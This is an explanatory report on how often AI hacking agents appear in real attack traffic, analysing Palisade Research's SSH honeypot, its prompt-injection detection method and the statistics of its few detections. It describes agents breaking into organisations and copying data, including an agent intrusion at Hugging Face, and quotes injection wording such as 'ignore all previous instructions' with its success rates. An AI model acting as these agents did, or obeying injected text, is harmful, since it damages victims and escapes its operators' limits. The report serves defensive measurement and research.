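# What the Small Number of AI Agents Caught in Real Attack Traffic Shows

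## AI hacking agents and the ways of looking for them

An AI hacking agent is a program, built around a language model, that breaks into computers and chooses its own steps. Attackers have used automated tools for decades, but most follow a fixed script, while an agent can change its plan when something doesn't work. How often agents take part in real attacks is an open question, and the evidence seems to conflict.

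One way to look for AI hacking agents is to put a decoy server on the internet, wait for attacks, and count how many come from AI agents. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the public dashboard of one such project, shows 16,629,593 attempts recorded up to December 2025. Fourteen of them, or about one in every 1.2 million, may have come from AI agents, and three of those passed a stricter test.

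Agents have also broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model to attack roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported the same way of working in every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure.

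AI hacking agents may still be rare, and the published cases may have been published because they are unusual. Or agents may already be fairly common, and decoy servers may be a poor place to find them. Much of the disagreement depends on what people count as an AI attack and where they look for one.

### What an agent is, and what it does in a break-in

A language model is a program that only produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over an enormous amount of writing. They then train it further on instructions paired with good answers, according to *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a survey of decoy systems and language models. If someone asks a model how to find out which services a server runs, it will write the right command, but it has no means of running it.

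Software around the model can close that gap. It sends the model a task and a description of some tools, such as a command line and a web browser. The model writes a command, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. The model then reads the result and writes the next command, and this repeats until the task is done or something stops the loop. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it chooses and carries out steps itself.

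The software around the model is called the harness, which *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) defines as the tools, instructions and control loop that wrap the model. Besides passing messages along, the harness can hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads them, cut off a command that takes too long, or run several commands at once. Some writers say "scaffolding" for much the same thing. Unit 42, the threat-intelligence team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker who used DeepSeek as the model and Hermes Agent as the harness. DeepSeek did the reasoning and wrote the code, while Hermes Agent gave it a terminal and relayed orders that the attacker sent over the messaging app Telegram. The person or group that sets an agent to work, in this case the attacker, is called the operator.

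Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "agent", even among the leading developers. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by whether the model directs its own process and tool use. Anthropic's definition is more useful for counting attacks because it gives a reason to exclude some cases. A script that tries ten thousand passwords overnight needs no human help, but it isn't an agent because it doesn't decide what to do next based on what it has read. A chatbot that writes malware isn't an agent either if a person has to use the malware.

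Break-ins follow fairly standard stages, whoever carries them out. Security teams often describe them with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, but a shorter version is enough here.

The agent starts by finding targets. It might scan a range of internet addresses, or query a search engine that indexes connected machines, to learn which ones run a certain program and in which version. Then it breaks in with a guessed password or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in the program. Once inside, it looks for credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that people and programs have left in configuration files and memory. It tries those credentials on other machines in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Finally, it copies out whatever data the operator wants, and it may also read through the data to pick out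 the valuable parts.

A script can do any one of these steps, but it has trouble connecting them. Suppose an exploit needs a web form that is open to anyone, and the form on one server asks for a login. A script records a failure and goes to the next address on its list. An agent can read the error, work out that the login is the obstacle, and look for a different flaw or a different server, though it can also misread the error and waste an hour. This ability to react is why people worry about agents, and it also gives defenders some hope of telling them apart from scripts.

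### Three degrees of AI involvement

"Hackers used AI" can describe very different events, and it helps to have an example of each.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person carries out the attack and uses a model for help. For example, a man who wants to get into a dental practice's computers might ask a chatbot to write an email that looks like it comes from a dental equipment supplier, and to help him with a bug in his password stealer. He then sends the email, waits for a receptionist to click, and logs in himself. What reaches the practice's computers may show no sign that he used a model.

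In an agent-run attack, the agent chooses and executes most of the steps, and a person decides at some points. For example, a gang might give an agent the addresses of 40 hotel booking sites. The agent scans them, finds one with a flaw, prepares an exploit and stops to ask whether it should go ahead. A gang member spends five minutes reading its summary and types "yes". Some hours later, the agent asks again before it copies the customer database. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported was an agent-run attack, since its operators had to approve the move from scouting to exploitation and the final choice of what to steal.

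In an autonomous attack, a human gives the first instruction and makes no further decisions. For example, an operator tells the agent to get into any company that runs an outdated version of a certain mail server and bring back the mailboxes, then goes to bed. The agent picks the companies, gets into one of them, and has the mailboxes ready by morning.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper on automation and autonomy in security tools, adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a six-level scale, from no tools at all to full autonomy. A system at the top level would handle every security task in all conditions without a person, which the paper treats as an aspiration. An autonomous attack, in the sense used here, requires much less. If an agent breaks into one poorly maintained server without help, that is an autonomous attack even if the agent fails on the next twenty.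 Someone who denies that autonomous hacking systems exist may therefore agree on all the facts with someone who points to an autonomous attack.

The same confusion can arise within a single page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, mentions an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work, and says two sentences later that nobody had reported general-purpose AI systems conducting end-to-end attacks in the real world. Both statements were accurate at the time, because the first is about an attack run by an agent and the second is about autonomous attacks. By July the second was out of date, because Hugging Face described its intrusion as the work of an agent system from end to end. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) contrasts this intrusion with earlier attacks, which had used AI to generate code, write phishing emails or automate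 single tasks. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that Google's threat researchers see a similar progression among attackers, from simple prompting to AI-assisted automation and then to agentic operations.

This also affects the Palisade number. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025), the paper behind the dashboard, states that the system looks for autonomous attackers and doesn't address the broader range of AI-assisted work. The man with the dental email could attack the decoy every day without being counted, while a security firm that counts every phishing email with machine-written text would count him each time. Palisade and the firm could therefore publish very different figures that are both correct.

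Agent-run attacks are harder to interpret from a decoy's records. When a gang member types "yes" to approve the agent's next command, the word goes into a chat window on the gang's own computer, and the target records only a pause between two commands. An autonomous agent might pause for just as long because its model is slow, so telling the two apart usually requires evidence from the operator's side.

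### Honeypots, and what usually attacks them

Such a decoy is called a honeypot. It is a system with no legitimate users that defenders set up to attract attackers and record what they do. Defenders have used honeypots since at least the 1980s. Nobody has an honest reason to log in to one, so nearly everything in its log is worth examining. On a working company server, by contrast, an intruder's commands are mixed in with millions of log entries from staff and ordinary programs, and finding them is slow.

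Bridges and colleagues place honeypots on a scale by how much of a real system they offer. The low end is a program that imitates a service such as SSH, the standard method for logging in to a remote machine and typing commands there. The visitor sees a login prompt, then some files, and gets plausible replies to common commands, but there is no real machine behind the replies, so an attacker has little to take over. The high end is an actual computer with an operating system. It is far more convincing because an attacker can do almost anything on it, but it costs more to run, and the attacker may use it to attack other people.

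Other systems fall in between, with some real functions and limits on the rest. Cowrie, a popular free SSH honeypot, is one of these, and Palisade built its decoys on a modified version of it.

Honeypots can often be recognized as imitations. Their replies may be slightly wrong, the machine may be presented as one type of system but have the memory of another, or whoever set it up may have left the default user names. Bridges and colleagues cite one study in which 20 telltale responses were enough to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the open internet. They also report experts' view that a low-interaction honeypot will probably never convince a skilled human attacker. The choice of honeypot therefore affects which attackers stay long enough to leave evidence.

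Most of the visitors are scripts. Reworr, in a post about the Palisade project, writes that bots constantly scan the internet for security flaws, and cites security reports that attribute nearly half of all internet traffic to bots of all kinds. A typical attack script works through a long list of addresses, tries common passwords or a known flaw on each, and runs the same few commands wherever it gets in. *Hunting for AI hackers*, another account of the project, reports that visitors changed SSH keys, which lets an attacker come back later without a password, changed system passwords, and gathered basic information about the machine.

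An interaction is one recorded attempt to engage with a honeypot. Rerunning a script takes almost no effort, so one attacker can produce thousands of interactions. A single internet address accounts for 156,368 of those on the Palisade Research dashboard. The 16.6 million interactions must therefore come from considerably fewer attackers, but nobody can work out how many from the total alone.

To find an agent in this traffic, a defender needs something that an agent would react to and a script would not. One option is prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model do something its operator did not ask for. It works because the model receives its operator's instructions and a server's welcome message as text in the same conversation, and may mistake a sentence in the message for an instruction. Criminals can use prompt injection against other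 people's AI assistants, and a honeypot uses it against the attacker.

The welcome message can include an instruction for any language model reading it to type a specific meaningless command before going on. A script won't understand the instruction and will carry on with its list, but an agent may obey. A curious person may obey too, so the method also needs a way to separate people from machines. Palisade Research's *LLM Honeypot Explainer* gives speed as the key factor, since a person needs time to read and type. An agent may also recognise the instruction as a trick and ignore it. Pasquini and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist such text.

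### Where an agent can be seen

A honeypot is one place from which to watch an attack. There are four altogether, and each keeps a different record.

- The attacked machine, decoy or real, records the connections that reach it and the commands that run on it.
- The AI developer's logs record what its users asked its models to do and what the models answered.
- The attacker's own server, if a researcher gets a look at it, holds the harness's settings and session logs, the lists of targets and the history of typed commands.
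- The forensic investigation afterwards collects traces from all the affected systems and reconstructs the order of events.

None of these methods can detect every AI hacking agent. The attacked machine has no record of the conversation between the model and its harness, so a defender there has to infer the agent's presence from its effects. A developer can read that conversation, but only for its own models. Anthropic says it sees only Claude use, and an attacker can avoid every developer's logs by using an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run on their own computers. Researchers see an attacker's server only when the attacker makes a mistake, and an investigation needs a victim who has noticed something wrong.

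These methods also count different things. A honeypot records interactions, a developer counts accounts or operations, and an investigator counts victims. A developer may close an account on its first day, before it reaches any victim, while a single agent could leave traces at dozens of victims. Ratios between these counts are therefore not meaningful. The difference in what is counted is also one reason why the fourteen possible agents at Palisade and the roughly thirty organisations in Anthropic's case don't directly contradict each other.

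The Hugging Face intrusion shows how much an observer's position affects what it can learn about an attack. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events, enough to reconstruct how the agents got in and which credentials they touched, but it still did not know which model was behind them. Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own and that it had been testing their hacking abilities, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

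## The SSH honeypot that counted AI agents

In 2024, two years before the Hugging Face intrusion, it wasn't clear whether anybody was using AI agents to attack ordinary servers. Reworr and Dmitrii Volkov tried to find out by running a honeypot on the open internet for Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The work began at a hackathon, and Reworr also submitted it as a four-week project for an AI alignment course. The honeypot has since recorded 14 possible agents among 16.6 million attempts.

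The project is an observational study. Reworr and Volkov set up decoy servers and recorded who connected to them. They did not choose the attackers and had no outside confirmation of which ones were AI agents, so their counts depend on a test that they could check only against their own agents.

### How the trap worked

The decoys ran a modified version of Cowrie. By default, according to its documentation, Cowrie uses Python to imitate a Unix system with fake files, and logs the passwords visitors try and the commands they type. Reworr and Volkov made it present a vulnerable version of SSH, and changed the default user names and standard replies to make it harder for attackers to recognise. They ran it on 10 internet addresses, and the decoys were in 10 countries, according to Palisade Research's summary of the project. To attract visitors, they had the addresses listed on Shodan and Censys,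 two search engines that hackers use to find internet-connected machines. They also pointed sensitive-looking domain names at the decoys, including one that suggested an Israeli government defence project.

The injected instruction appeared in the banner, the message the server displayed when someone connected. It also appeared in some of the files and in the output of common commands, such as the one that prints the operating system's name.

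The wording of the instruction strongly affects whether agents follow it. Before the launch, Palisade Research tested several versions on two kinds of hacking agent, both built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One kind alternated between a written thought and an action, while the other reasoned step by step in writing. An order to ignore all previous instructions worked 82% of the time on one kind and 6% of the time on the other. Text presented as an "important message", a method from a security test suite called AgentDojo, worked every time on both. The honeypot used the "important message" method.

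If a visitor did what the message asked, the honeypot sent a second request for the visitor's system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives an agent. These might reveal what the operator wanted and perhaps who the operator was, which would be much better evidence than an odd command in a log. The system prompt was also harder to get. Lab agents revealed theirs in 40% of the trials, so Reworr and Volkov asked for it only after the first request had worked.

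The last step was to measure how fast the visitor responded, because a person could also answer the honeypot's questions easily. Palisade Research's explainer gives the example of asking what sound cats make. Across 173 responses, Reworr and Volkov's GPT-4o agents took 1.2 seconds on average, and typically less than 1.7 seconds, while human testers needed several seconds. The researchers used 1.7 seconds as the rough boundary, though the explainer gives 1.5.

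Response speed alone can't identify agents, because ordinary scripts are even faster. Reworr and Volkov timed 13,638 responses from bots that had attacked the decoys, and the average was 0.67 seconds. A visitor that acts on the message is a potential detection, since a script wouldn't understand it. If the visitor also responds faster than a person could, it is a confirmed detection.

The count leaves out any agent that ignores the message, however fast it is. The perfect success rate in the lab came from GPT-4o agents that the researchers had built themselves, and it may not carry over to an agent that a criminal built on a different model. In a later paper, Pasquini and colleagues, including Reworr, found prompt injection generally unreliable against frontier models.

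### The counts over time

The first version of the paper came out in October 2024, after a trial of a few weeks. Palisade Research updated it in January 2025. The later figures come from the dashboard.

| Date | Attempts | Potential detections | Attempts per potential detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 800,000 | 6 | 133,000 |
| January 2025 | 8,130,731 | 8 | 1,016,000 |
| February 2025 | 10,832,565 | 8 | 1,354,000 |
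| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 1,188,000 |

The dashboard's latest figures are from December 2025. They are a year old and predate the Hugging Face intrusion by seven months, so they don't show how common agents were in 2026.

The honeypot had one confirmed detection by February 2025 and three by December. Dropzone AI's *AI Hackers in the Wild*, an undated post by a company that sells AI tools to security teams, reports the dashboard's figures from some point in between, when it had recorded 12.4 million attempts. It then showed nine potential detections, three of them confirmed (the post's summary gives two). If three is right, the five detections that followed were all unconfirmed.

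The dashboard's records also changed in ways that a simple running total wouldn't. In February 2025, Palisade Research listed a visit from an address in Singapore as only a potential detection. In December, the address still had a single visit, but it was now listed as confirmed. Somebody had evidently reviewed the old session, or the criteria had changed. An address with 100,248 attempts in February is also missing from December's list of the busiest addresses, even though the list includes addresses with far fewer. Neither change affects the overall picture much, but the reclassified visit is one of only three confirmed detections.

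The first row of the table is the strangest. Six of the first eight detections came in the first few weeks, when the honeypot recorded one potential agent per 133,000 attempts. In the next 7.3 million attempts it recorded two, or one per 3.7 million. If these rates reflect actual use, the use of AI agents fell 27-fold over the last months of 2024, which is hard to believe given that models were getting better and cheaper.

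People who knew about the project before the October paper could have caused the six detections by trying their own AI agents on the honeypot, though there is no direct evidence that they did. The paper's readers can't have caused the detections, because the paper already reported them.

The list of addresses suggests a simpler explanation for the early burst: one visitor may have come back several times and then lost interest. Palisade Research attributes four of the eight detections on the February dashboard to one address and two to another that differs only in the last number, by two. The two addresses very likely belong to the same network, and quite possibly to the same person. The list has no dates, however, so it isn't certain that these six visits are the six from the first weeks.

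### A fast visitor and a slow one

Palisade Research published the timing of two sessions, which is the most detailed public information on what a detection consists of.

In the fast session, the visitor followed the "important message" once. The paper plots 37 time intervals, with a mean of 1.63 seconds and a median of 1.72, so the visit lasted about a minute. The honeypot then asked for the system prompt but didn't get it.

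This visitor was most likely an AI agent, though it was slower than the lab agents, whose median was 1.06 seconds. Its median was slightly above the 1.7-second boundary and clearly above the 1.5 seconds in the explainer, so whether the session passes depends on how strictly one reads the rule. But a person would struggle to keep up that pace for 37 intervals while reading the output, and a script wouldn't have understood the message. The failure to get the system prompt is weak evidence either way, since attempts to get it also failed in 60% of the trials on known agents.

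The agent's purpose is much less clear. Dropzone AI points out that the confirmed agents may have been academic or research experiments. A student testing a homemade hacking agent on a badly protected machine found through Shodan would leave the same log as a criminal. Reworr also found no meaningful difference between the suspected agents' attacks and everyone else's. That fits experiments fairly well, because someone who only wants to do what a script does has little reason to pay for a model. It also fits a criminal trying out a new tool on easy targets. A captured system prompt might have settled the question.

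The slow session came earlier. Its 266 intervals had a mean of 5.9 seconds and a median of 4.3, and added up to about 26 minutes. Pauses often exceeded 10 seconds. This visitor also followed the injected instructions. Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who happened to comply, but allowed that it could have been a slow agent.

They were probably right that this was a person. Half the pauses were shorter than 4.3 seconds and many were more than twice that long, which is roughly what happens when someone types a short familiar command, stops to read a page of output, then types another. This spread is better evidence than the six-second average, because a large model on a busy server can also take six seconds. A hacker who noticed a message apparently meant for a language model might follow it out of curiosity, or to see what the server's owner was trying to do. An agent's pauses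 can vary too, since a model needs more time to write a longer command, so the timing doesn't completely rule one out.

A visitor like this still counts as a potential detection because it passed the only test the category requires. So the people who recorded the early detections think at least one was probably a false positive, meaning a script or a person wrongly flagged as an AI agent. If the slow visitor was also the one who kept returning from the two neighbouring addresses, a curious person could account for most of the early count, though the published data neither confirms this nor rules it out.

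Reworr also considered the opposite problem, that an operator could add pauses to make an agent look human. Reworr answered that the pauses would make the agent less useful for mass hacking, since each target would take much longer, and that the honeypot would still record it as a potential detection. But the records would give no good way to tell the disguised agent from a curious person in the same category. Because the confirmed count excludes slow agents and the potential count can include people, the true number of agents that took the bait could be anywhere from three to fourteen. Any agents that didn't take it would add to the total.

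### Attempts are not attackers

The dashboard's lists show why 14 detections among 16.6 million attempts cannot be read as 14 AI attackers among 16.6 million attackers.

The 14 detections came from seven addresses. One address in Thailand produced four, the two neighbouring addresses produced four and two, and the remaining four addresses produced one each. If the neighbouring addresses belonged to a single visitor, there were six visitors in all. The ten busiest addresses on Palisade Research's December list made 807,857 attempts between them, slightly more than the honeypot had recorded in total when the first paper came out. Two of the ten made more than 130,000 each.

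Scripts dominate the total because rerunning them takes so little money or time. An agent has to call a model for every step, which takes more of both, so its operator has a reason to be more selective. Even if half of all attackers used agents, the agents might still account for a tiny share of the attempts.

The number of attackers is unknown. If the average attacker made 1,000 attempts, there would have been about 16,600 attackers, and seven of them would be one in 2,400. With an average of 10,000 attempts, seven would be one in 240. Both shares are small, but they are hundreds or thousands of times larger than one in 1.2 million. These averages are made up, however, and the detections may include people.

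Counting addresses would help, although the number of addresses can still differ from the number of attackers. Someone who controls a network of hijacked computers can attack from thousands of addresses, and several people can share one rented server. Dropzone AI also notes that attackers can route their traffic through proxies, so the countries on the dashboard may be a poor guide to where the attackers were.

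Agents seem to have become more common if detections are counted per attempt, but less common if they are counted per month. From the launch to February 2025, the decoys recorded at least two million attempts a month, with one potential detection per 1.35 million attempts. From then until December, they recorded only about 600,000 attempts a month, with one potential detection per 970,000. Perhaps the scripts went to other targets, or Palisade ran fewer decoys. But the first period had eight detections in about five months, and the second had six in about ten. Neither trend is strong evidence, because there were so few visitors, and four of the six detections in the second period were visits from Thailand.

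### Reading the count as an adoption curve

Reworr concluded that AI hacking agents were real but rare. By early January 2025, the honeypot had recorded seven potential detections and one confirmed, and Reworr put agents' share at about 0.0001% of attacks. Reworr compared this with a theory of how new technologies spread, which calls the first 2.5% of adopters "innovators". Agents made up far less than 2.5% of each month's attempts, so Reworr placed them in the innovator stage.

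The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the number. The 2.5% in the theory is a share of the people who adopt something, while the honeypot measured a share of attempts. Suppose there are 100 attackers, of whom three use agents that make ten attempts each and 97 use scripts that make 50,000 attempts each. Three per cent of the attackers have adopted agents, so adoption is past the innovator stage, but the agents account for only 30 of about 4.85 million attempts, or 0.0006%. Somebody who applied the 2.5% line to attempts would conclude that adoption had barely begun, and would keep making that mistake until each agent made nearly as many attempts as each script.

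It's also unclear who belongs on the curve, because the theory's percentages are shares of everyone who will eventually adopt the technology. Some of the people who run password-guessing scripts against SSH servers may never switch to agents, because the scripts already do what they want. Dropzone AI similarly attributes the scarcity of agents to the old tools being reliable, fast and cheap to deploy, while agents need careful engineering and often fail. If that stays true for this kind of attack, the honeypot could record very few agents for years while other kinds of attackers adopt them. Its low share of agents then wouldn't show how far adoption had progressed in hacking as a whole.

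Reworr and Volkov warned that the decoys recorded only a narrow slice of global attack traffic, and that attackers with more valuable or better protected targets might use methods that an open SSH server would never record. They described the detection methods as new and tested only in a limited deployment, so both evasion and false positives needed further study. Reworr also planned to measure the method's accuracy, including how many real agents it catches and how many of its detections are wrong. Estimating the number of agents from the number of detections would require both figures, and even then, fourteen detections are so few that chance alone would leave a wide range of possible rates.

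Reworr also argued that agents would have trouble evading the method completely, because making a model immune to prompt injection looked like an unsolvable problem. The honeypot also only needs to make an agent behave differently from a script, which should be easier than making it do something harmful. This is a reason to expect that some message will work on any given model, but not necessarily the one on the server when an agent connects. Reworr accepted that the injections would need regular updates.

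Still, there is some evidence that agents were rare. For more than a year the decoys were easy to find and easy to break into, and only seven addresses did what the message asked. Palisade's own agents had obeyed that message every time. If a large share of the people who attack SSH servers in bulk had switched to similar agents by 2025, the honeypot should have caught far more of them, whichever unit one counts in. Reworr's claim that agents were at a very early stage "for mass hacking" is therefore reasonable, at least for agents that fall for the trap. The honeypot gives less support to Reworr's broader claim that agents were not yet a significant force in real-world cyber operations, because that claim also covers espionage groups and careful criminals who may never have tried a password on any of the ten decoys.

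## What a small count can and cannot bound

Seven addresses took Palisade's bait, but that doesn't show how many people were using AI hacking agents. Nobody can work that out from the count directly. What one can do is assume some number of operators, calculate how many detections they would produce, and compare the answer with the count:

Expected detections = (number of agent operators) × (contact probability) × (sensitivity) + false positives

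"Expected" means the average over many repeats, so it can be a fraction. The formula counts each operator once, no matter how often its agent returns, so the seven addresses fit it better than the 14 visits.

### The four numbers behind a count

Most people want to know the number of agent operators. That number includes everyone who used an agent to attack something while the decoys were running, even if the agent never contacted an SSH server.

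Contact probability is the chance that a given attacker reaches one of the honeypots, and it depends mostly on how the attacker picks targets. The internet has about 3.70 billion usable IPv4 addresses (the older type), according to *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026). An attacker who tries one at random has a one in 370 million chance of hitting one of Palisade's ten honeypots, while an attacker who tries them all will reach every honeypot. More honeypots and better bait raise the contact probability, and an attacker's ability to recognise and skip honeypots lowers it.

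Sensitivity is the chance that the method flags an AI agent that has reached the honeypot. The method can miss an agent that ignores the injected message or never reads it because its harness cuts off long output. Sensitivity can vary a lot even between agents built on the same model. In Palisade's own tests, the rates for one wording were 82% with one such agent and 6% with another.

The formula adds false positives at the end because they would turn up even if there were no agents at all.

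The formula multiplies the number of operators, the contact probability and the sensitivity, so a low value for any one of them is enough to make the count small. Ten operators would produce seven detections on average if they all reached the decoys and their agents obeyed the message 70% of the time. So would 700 operators who all reached the decoys if 1% of their agents obeyed, or 70,000 operators if one in 5,000 reached a decoy and half of those agents obeyed. Seven curious people and no agents would also produce a count of seven. Telling these four cases apart takes information beyond the count, such as tests of how often current agents obey these messages or evidence about how attackers choose their targets.

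### How far chance can move a small count

Even if the contact probability and the sensitivity were known exactly, the count would still vary by chance. A honeypot that catches five agents a year on average will catch three in some years and eight in others. If the catches are independent and come at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of exactly k catches is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!, where μ is the average count.

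The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% interval for the true average. For a count of seven, the interval runs from 2.8 to 14.4. Seven or more detections would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average were 2.8, and seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 14.4. The limits below come from McGill University's *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable*.

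| Count | What it stands for in the Palisade data | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no detections, for comparison) | 0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | Confirmed detections | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| 7 | Addresses with a potential detection | 2.8 | 14.4 |
| 14 | Potential detections | 7.7 | 23.5 |

So even with a flawless method, seven detections would leave a fivefold range for the true average, and three would leave a fourteenfold range.

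The interval for 14 is the least trustworthy, even though it is the narrowest relative to its count. *Calculating and Comparing the Annualized Relapse Rate and Estimating the Confidence Interval* (Akaishi, Ishii and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem for patients whose illness comes back. The simple calculation needs a relapse rate that doesn't differ much between patients or over time, and the Poisson distribution fits badly when the counts vary more than it predicts. Palisade's visits don't meet this condition, because at a steady rate per attempt the honeypot should have had about 0.7 potential detections after its first 800,000 attempts. It had six, which would happen by chance only about once in 14,000 times. Counting addresses removes the repeat visits from each address, which is another reason to prefer seven.

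When the count is zero, the rule of three gives a quick upper bound. If a share p of all attackers are agents, the probability of finding none among n attackers is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after a count of zero the true share is below 3/n with 95% confidence. (The table has 3.7 for zero because it leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one.) Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who haven't yet had a disaster with some operation, if n is above 30. A surgeon with 60 successful operations and no disasters can be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below 5%.

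A honeypot owner who examines 600 attackers and finds no agents can say that agents are probably fewer than one in 200 of the attackers who come to that honeypot. The 600 has to be a count of attackers rather than connections, so a script that connects 150,000 times still counts as one.

These limits account only for chance. If every criminal's agent ignored the "important message", the honeypot would record no agents however long it ran. The rule of three would then give an ever smaller upper limit for the share of agents, even if the true share were a third. More data reduces the error from chance, but it doesn't correct for a test that fails or a decoy in the wrong place. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of servers that give AI models access to tools, draws on internet measurement to make the similar point that hand-picked samples give systematically biased estimates of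 how common something is. Ten baited SSH servers are a hand-picked sample of the places an attacker might go.

### When most alarms are false

Bias can also push the count up. If agents are very rare, even an excellent test will produce mostly false positives, because non-agents far outnumber agents.

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), works through this for ordinary security alarms, using a small office network that produces 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Suppose the alarm catches both intrusions and goes off wrongly for only one harmless event in 100,000. There are then about three alarms a day, one of them false, so 66% of alarms are right. If the alarm goes off wrongly for one event in 1,000, which still sounds good, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are right.

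Suppose that one in a million visitors to a honeypot is an agent, and that the test catches every agent but also wrongly flags one non-agent in a million. Among ten million visitors, the test flags all ten agents and about ten non-agents, so about half of its detections are wrong. If it catches only half of the agents, five detections are right and about ten are wrong.

Showing in a lab that a test wrongly flags fewer than one in a million non-agents would be very hard. By the rule of three, the test would have to run on three million non-agents without a single wrong flag. The honeypot's own records are more useful. Even if all 14 potential detections were wrong, the method would have made only one such mistake per 1.2 million attempts. The method therefore rarely flags a non-agent, but every agent it has reported could still be a false positive.

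How likely that is depends on where the mistakes come from. The welcome banner contained a request for one fixed command, which a badly written script might just conceivably copy and send back. Palisade Research put another request in the output of a common command, for the visitor to add the name of the first US president, which a script couldn't do by copying. People are a more likely source of mistakes. If they are the source, the number of false positives depends on how many curious people log in by hand, and hardly at all on the millions of scripted attempts. The speed test should remove most of these people, so the three confirmed detections are much less likely to be false positives of this kind than the other eleven.

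### Three ways to choose targets

Contact probability varies most, so the three cases below focus on it. Each assumes that 100 operators use AI agents and that an agent that reaches a decoy obeys the message half of the time. Both figures are made up for illustration.

The number of SSH servers has been measured. *Charting The SSH Multiverse* (Moore, 2025) found about 22 million addresses that accepted connections on SSH's usual port, of which about 15.4 million got as far as the login stage. A scan for *Terrapin Attack* (2023), a paper on a flaw in SSH, found 15.2 million servers in October 2023. The security firm Forescout gives a much higher figure for May 2026, over 160 million, based on data from the search engines Shodan and Censys, which probably include SSH servers on other ports. The calculations here use 15.4 million because Palisade's decoys imitated ordinary SSH servers.

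**Sweeping the whole internet.** Each operator scans for SSH servers and sends an agent to every one. The scan is easy: *Exposed by Design* reports that the scanner ZMap can cover all IPv4 addresses in under an hour. Every operator reaches all ten decoys, so the contact probability is 1, and the 100 operators produce 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50 detections.

The agents' part is slower. At one minute per server, a single agent would need 29 years to visit 15.4 million servers, though 1,000 copies could do it in 11 days. The next case covers an operator who scans everything but sends the agent only to a few promising servers.

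Suppose each operator's agent picks 300 SSH servers at random from a search engine's results. The chance that one of them is a decoy is 300 × 10 / 15.4 million, or about one in 5,100. Together, the 100 operators would produce 0.01 detections on average, so the honeypot would probably have to run for a hundred such periods to catch one agent.

**Attacking chosen organisations.** Each operator picks 30 organisations, as in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, and the agent attacks only their machines. The contact probability is close to zero because the decoys belong to no real organisation, though someone interested in Israel's defence ministry might come across the decoy with the Israeli defence name. At a guessed probability of one in 100,000, the 100 operators produce 0.0005 detections.

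The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual count if the 100 operators exist, divided by its probability if they don't. It measures how much the count should change someone's mind about each case. Suppose other visitors, such as curious people and students with homemade agents, would produce seven detections on average by themselves, which is the assumption that best fits the count without the 100 operators. If the operators add λ expected detections, the probability of seven is multiplied by e^(−λ) × ((7 + λ) / 7)^7.

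The last column below gives a looser limit, which assumes that all seven detections came from this kind of operator. It is the upper Poisson limit for seven detections, 14.4, divided by the product of the contact probability and the sensitivity.

| How operators choose targets | Contact probability | Expected detections from 100 operators | Odds against the 100 operators from a count of seven | Most operators that fit the count |
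|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every SSH server | 1 | 50 | 2 quadrillion to 1 | 29 |
| 300 servers from a search engine | 1 in 5,100 | 0.01 | 1 to 1 | 148,000 |
| 30 chosen organisations | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0005 | 1 to 1 | 2.9 million |

Under these assumptions, the count all but rules out 100 operators who sweep the whole internet. Even 20 would be hard to reconcile with it, at odds of about 44 to 1 against. For the other two kinds of operator, the odds are so close to even that the count is no evidence either way. Anyone who believed in 2025 that hundreds of criminals were sweeping SSH servers with easily fooled agents should have dropped the idea when the dashboard's figures came out, but the figures were no reason to stop believing that hundreds were using agents on chosen companies.

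The figure of two quadrillion shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on agents obeying the message half the time. If they obey 5% of the time, the odds against 100 sweeping operators fall to about 3 to 1, and at 1% they are almost even. A modern agent that recognises the trick could therefore sweep every SSH server in the world without affecting the count.

The search-engine case is also less certain than the table suggests, because Palisade's decoys advertised a vulnerable version of SSH, which an agent might search for. If that search returned 50,000 servers and the agent picked 300 of them, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching a decoy. The 100 operators would then produce about three detections, and the limit would fall from 148,000 operators to about 500. The odds against there being 100 operators would still be less than 2 to 1. If agents did not search for the vulnerable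 version and we used Forescout's number of servers, the limit would rise to about 1.5 million. So for operators who use search engines, the limit can be anything from a few hundred to more than a million, depending on what they search for.

### When finding nothing is evidence

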